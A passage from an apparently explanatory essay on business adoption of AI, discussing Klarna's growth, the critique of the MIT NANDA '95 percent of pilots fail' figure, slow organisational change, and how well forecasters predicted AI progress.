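The mistake does not seem to have done Klarna lasting harm. In the third quarter of 2026, the value of purchases through Klarna rose 24 percent in the United States and 7 percent elsewhere, and spending on its card more than doubled to $4.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). This growth doesn't prove that the customer service is good, but a company in serious trouble with its customers would be unlikely to grow like this. Klarna could also correct its mistake fairly cheaply, since recruiting customer-service agents is much easier than changing how an old factory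 works.

*The GenAI Divide*, a report published in the summer of 2025 by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, stated that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted number about adopting AI in haste. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of about 300 AI projects that companies had made public.

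The report found that 60 percent of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. So one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. People usually repeat the finding as "95 percent of AI pilots fail", but that 95 percent includes the 80 percent of organisations that never ran a pilot. General chatbots did much better, with about 40 percent of organisations putting them into use.

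The evidence has other weaknesses. People who attend industry conferences and agree to an interview are not a representative sample, and the researchers relied on what interviewees said rather than company accounts. The researchers also looked for results about six months after a pilot, when the J-curve implies a loss even from projects that later succeed. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, the kind of system its report recommended.

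Technology analyst Benedict Evans (not the Evans who interviewed Norm Judah) says in *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026) that roughly half of pilots succeed. He calls this normal, since a pilot is meant to find out whether something works. He doesn't name the data behind his figure, so it is no firmer than the other one. Whether the true rate is a quarter or a half, a firm should expect several of its pilots to fail and keep each one small enough that the failures don't matter.

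### Fast technology and slow organisations

Evans thinks companies will change slowly however good AI becomes. Most people don't look for ways to automate their work. A good divorce lawyer thinks about her clients, not about software that might help her, so she may not notice a task that AI could take over. Even if she does, she can't change how everyone else works. A process such as paying suppliers may involve 50 or 500 people in five departments, several computer systems and several sets of regulations. Changing it takes a formal decision, a purchase and, in his example, an 18-month sales process.

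In his account, large companies have given everyone an AI assistant, but only a few employees use it heavily and many hardly use it. These companies have hundreds of processes but have run perhaps five or ten pilots. He compares handing out the assistants to giving every employee a spreadsheet program in 1983, which was worth doing but did not transform how a company handled its invoices.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask whether trials could be made faster, and a manager can ask the same about the slowest step in a firm.

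Others point out that sceptics have repeatedly underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

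Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent and the result was 40.7, but they underestimated AI's score on a computer hacking test by 20 points. People seem to have predicted AI reasonably well a year ahead and much less well over longer periods. A firm planning a three-year reorganisation therefore can't rely on forecasts of what the models will be able to do when it ends.

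Todd's results are compatible with what Evans and Kapoor and colleagues say, because they concern different things. Todd also correctly agreed with most forecasters that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now. The models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and customers spent more on them than expected, but most firms that use AI had changed nothing else about their business to use it.

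A firm will therefore often be able to buy the AI it needs before it is ready to use it. Waiting for a better model makes sense if current models can't do what the firm needs. But if the problem is that nobody knows how exceptions to a procedure get approved, or that half the customer records are on paper, the next model may help with the work, but the firm will still have to decide who is responsible for what.

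A company can start the slow work before it buys AI, and the purchase is the part that gains most from waiting. Suppose the claims company needs two of its three years to put its records in order, write down how staff handle unusual claims, and agree which decisions need a person. Little of this work depends on which model the company eventually uses, so it can start now, choose its software at the beginning of the third year, and still be ready for the bidding.

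AI might also shorten the work, as it did for Enveda's regulatory documents. If it cut the three years to two, the claims company could safely have waited a year. But the company would have to be confident of that before it delayed, and it would be risking $600,000 to save $200,000. If it starts now and the work goes faster than planned, it finishes early and the savings of $100,000 a year begin sooner.
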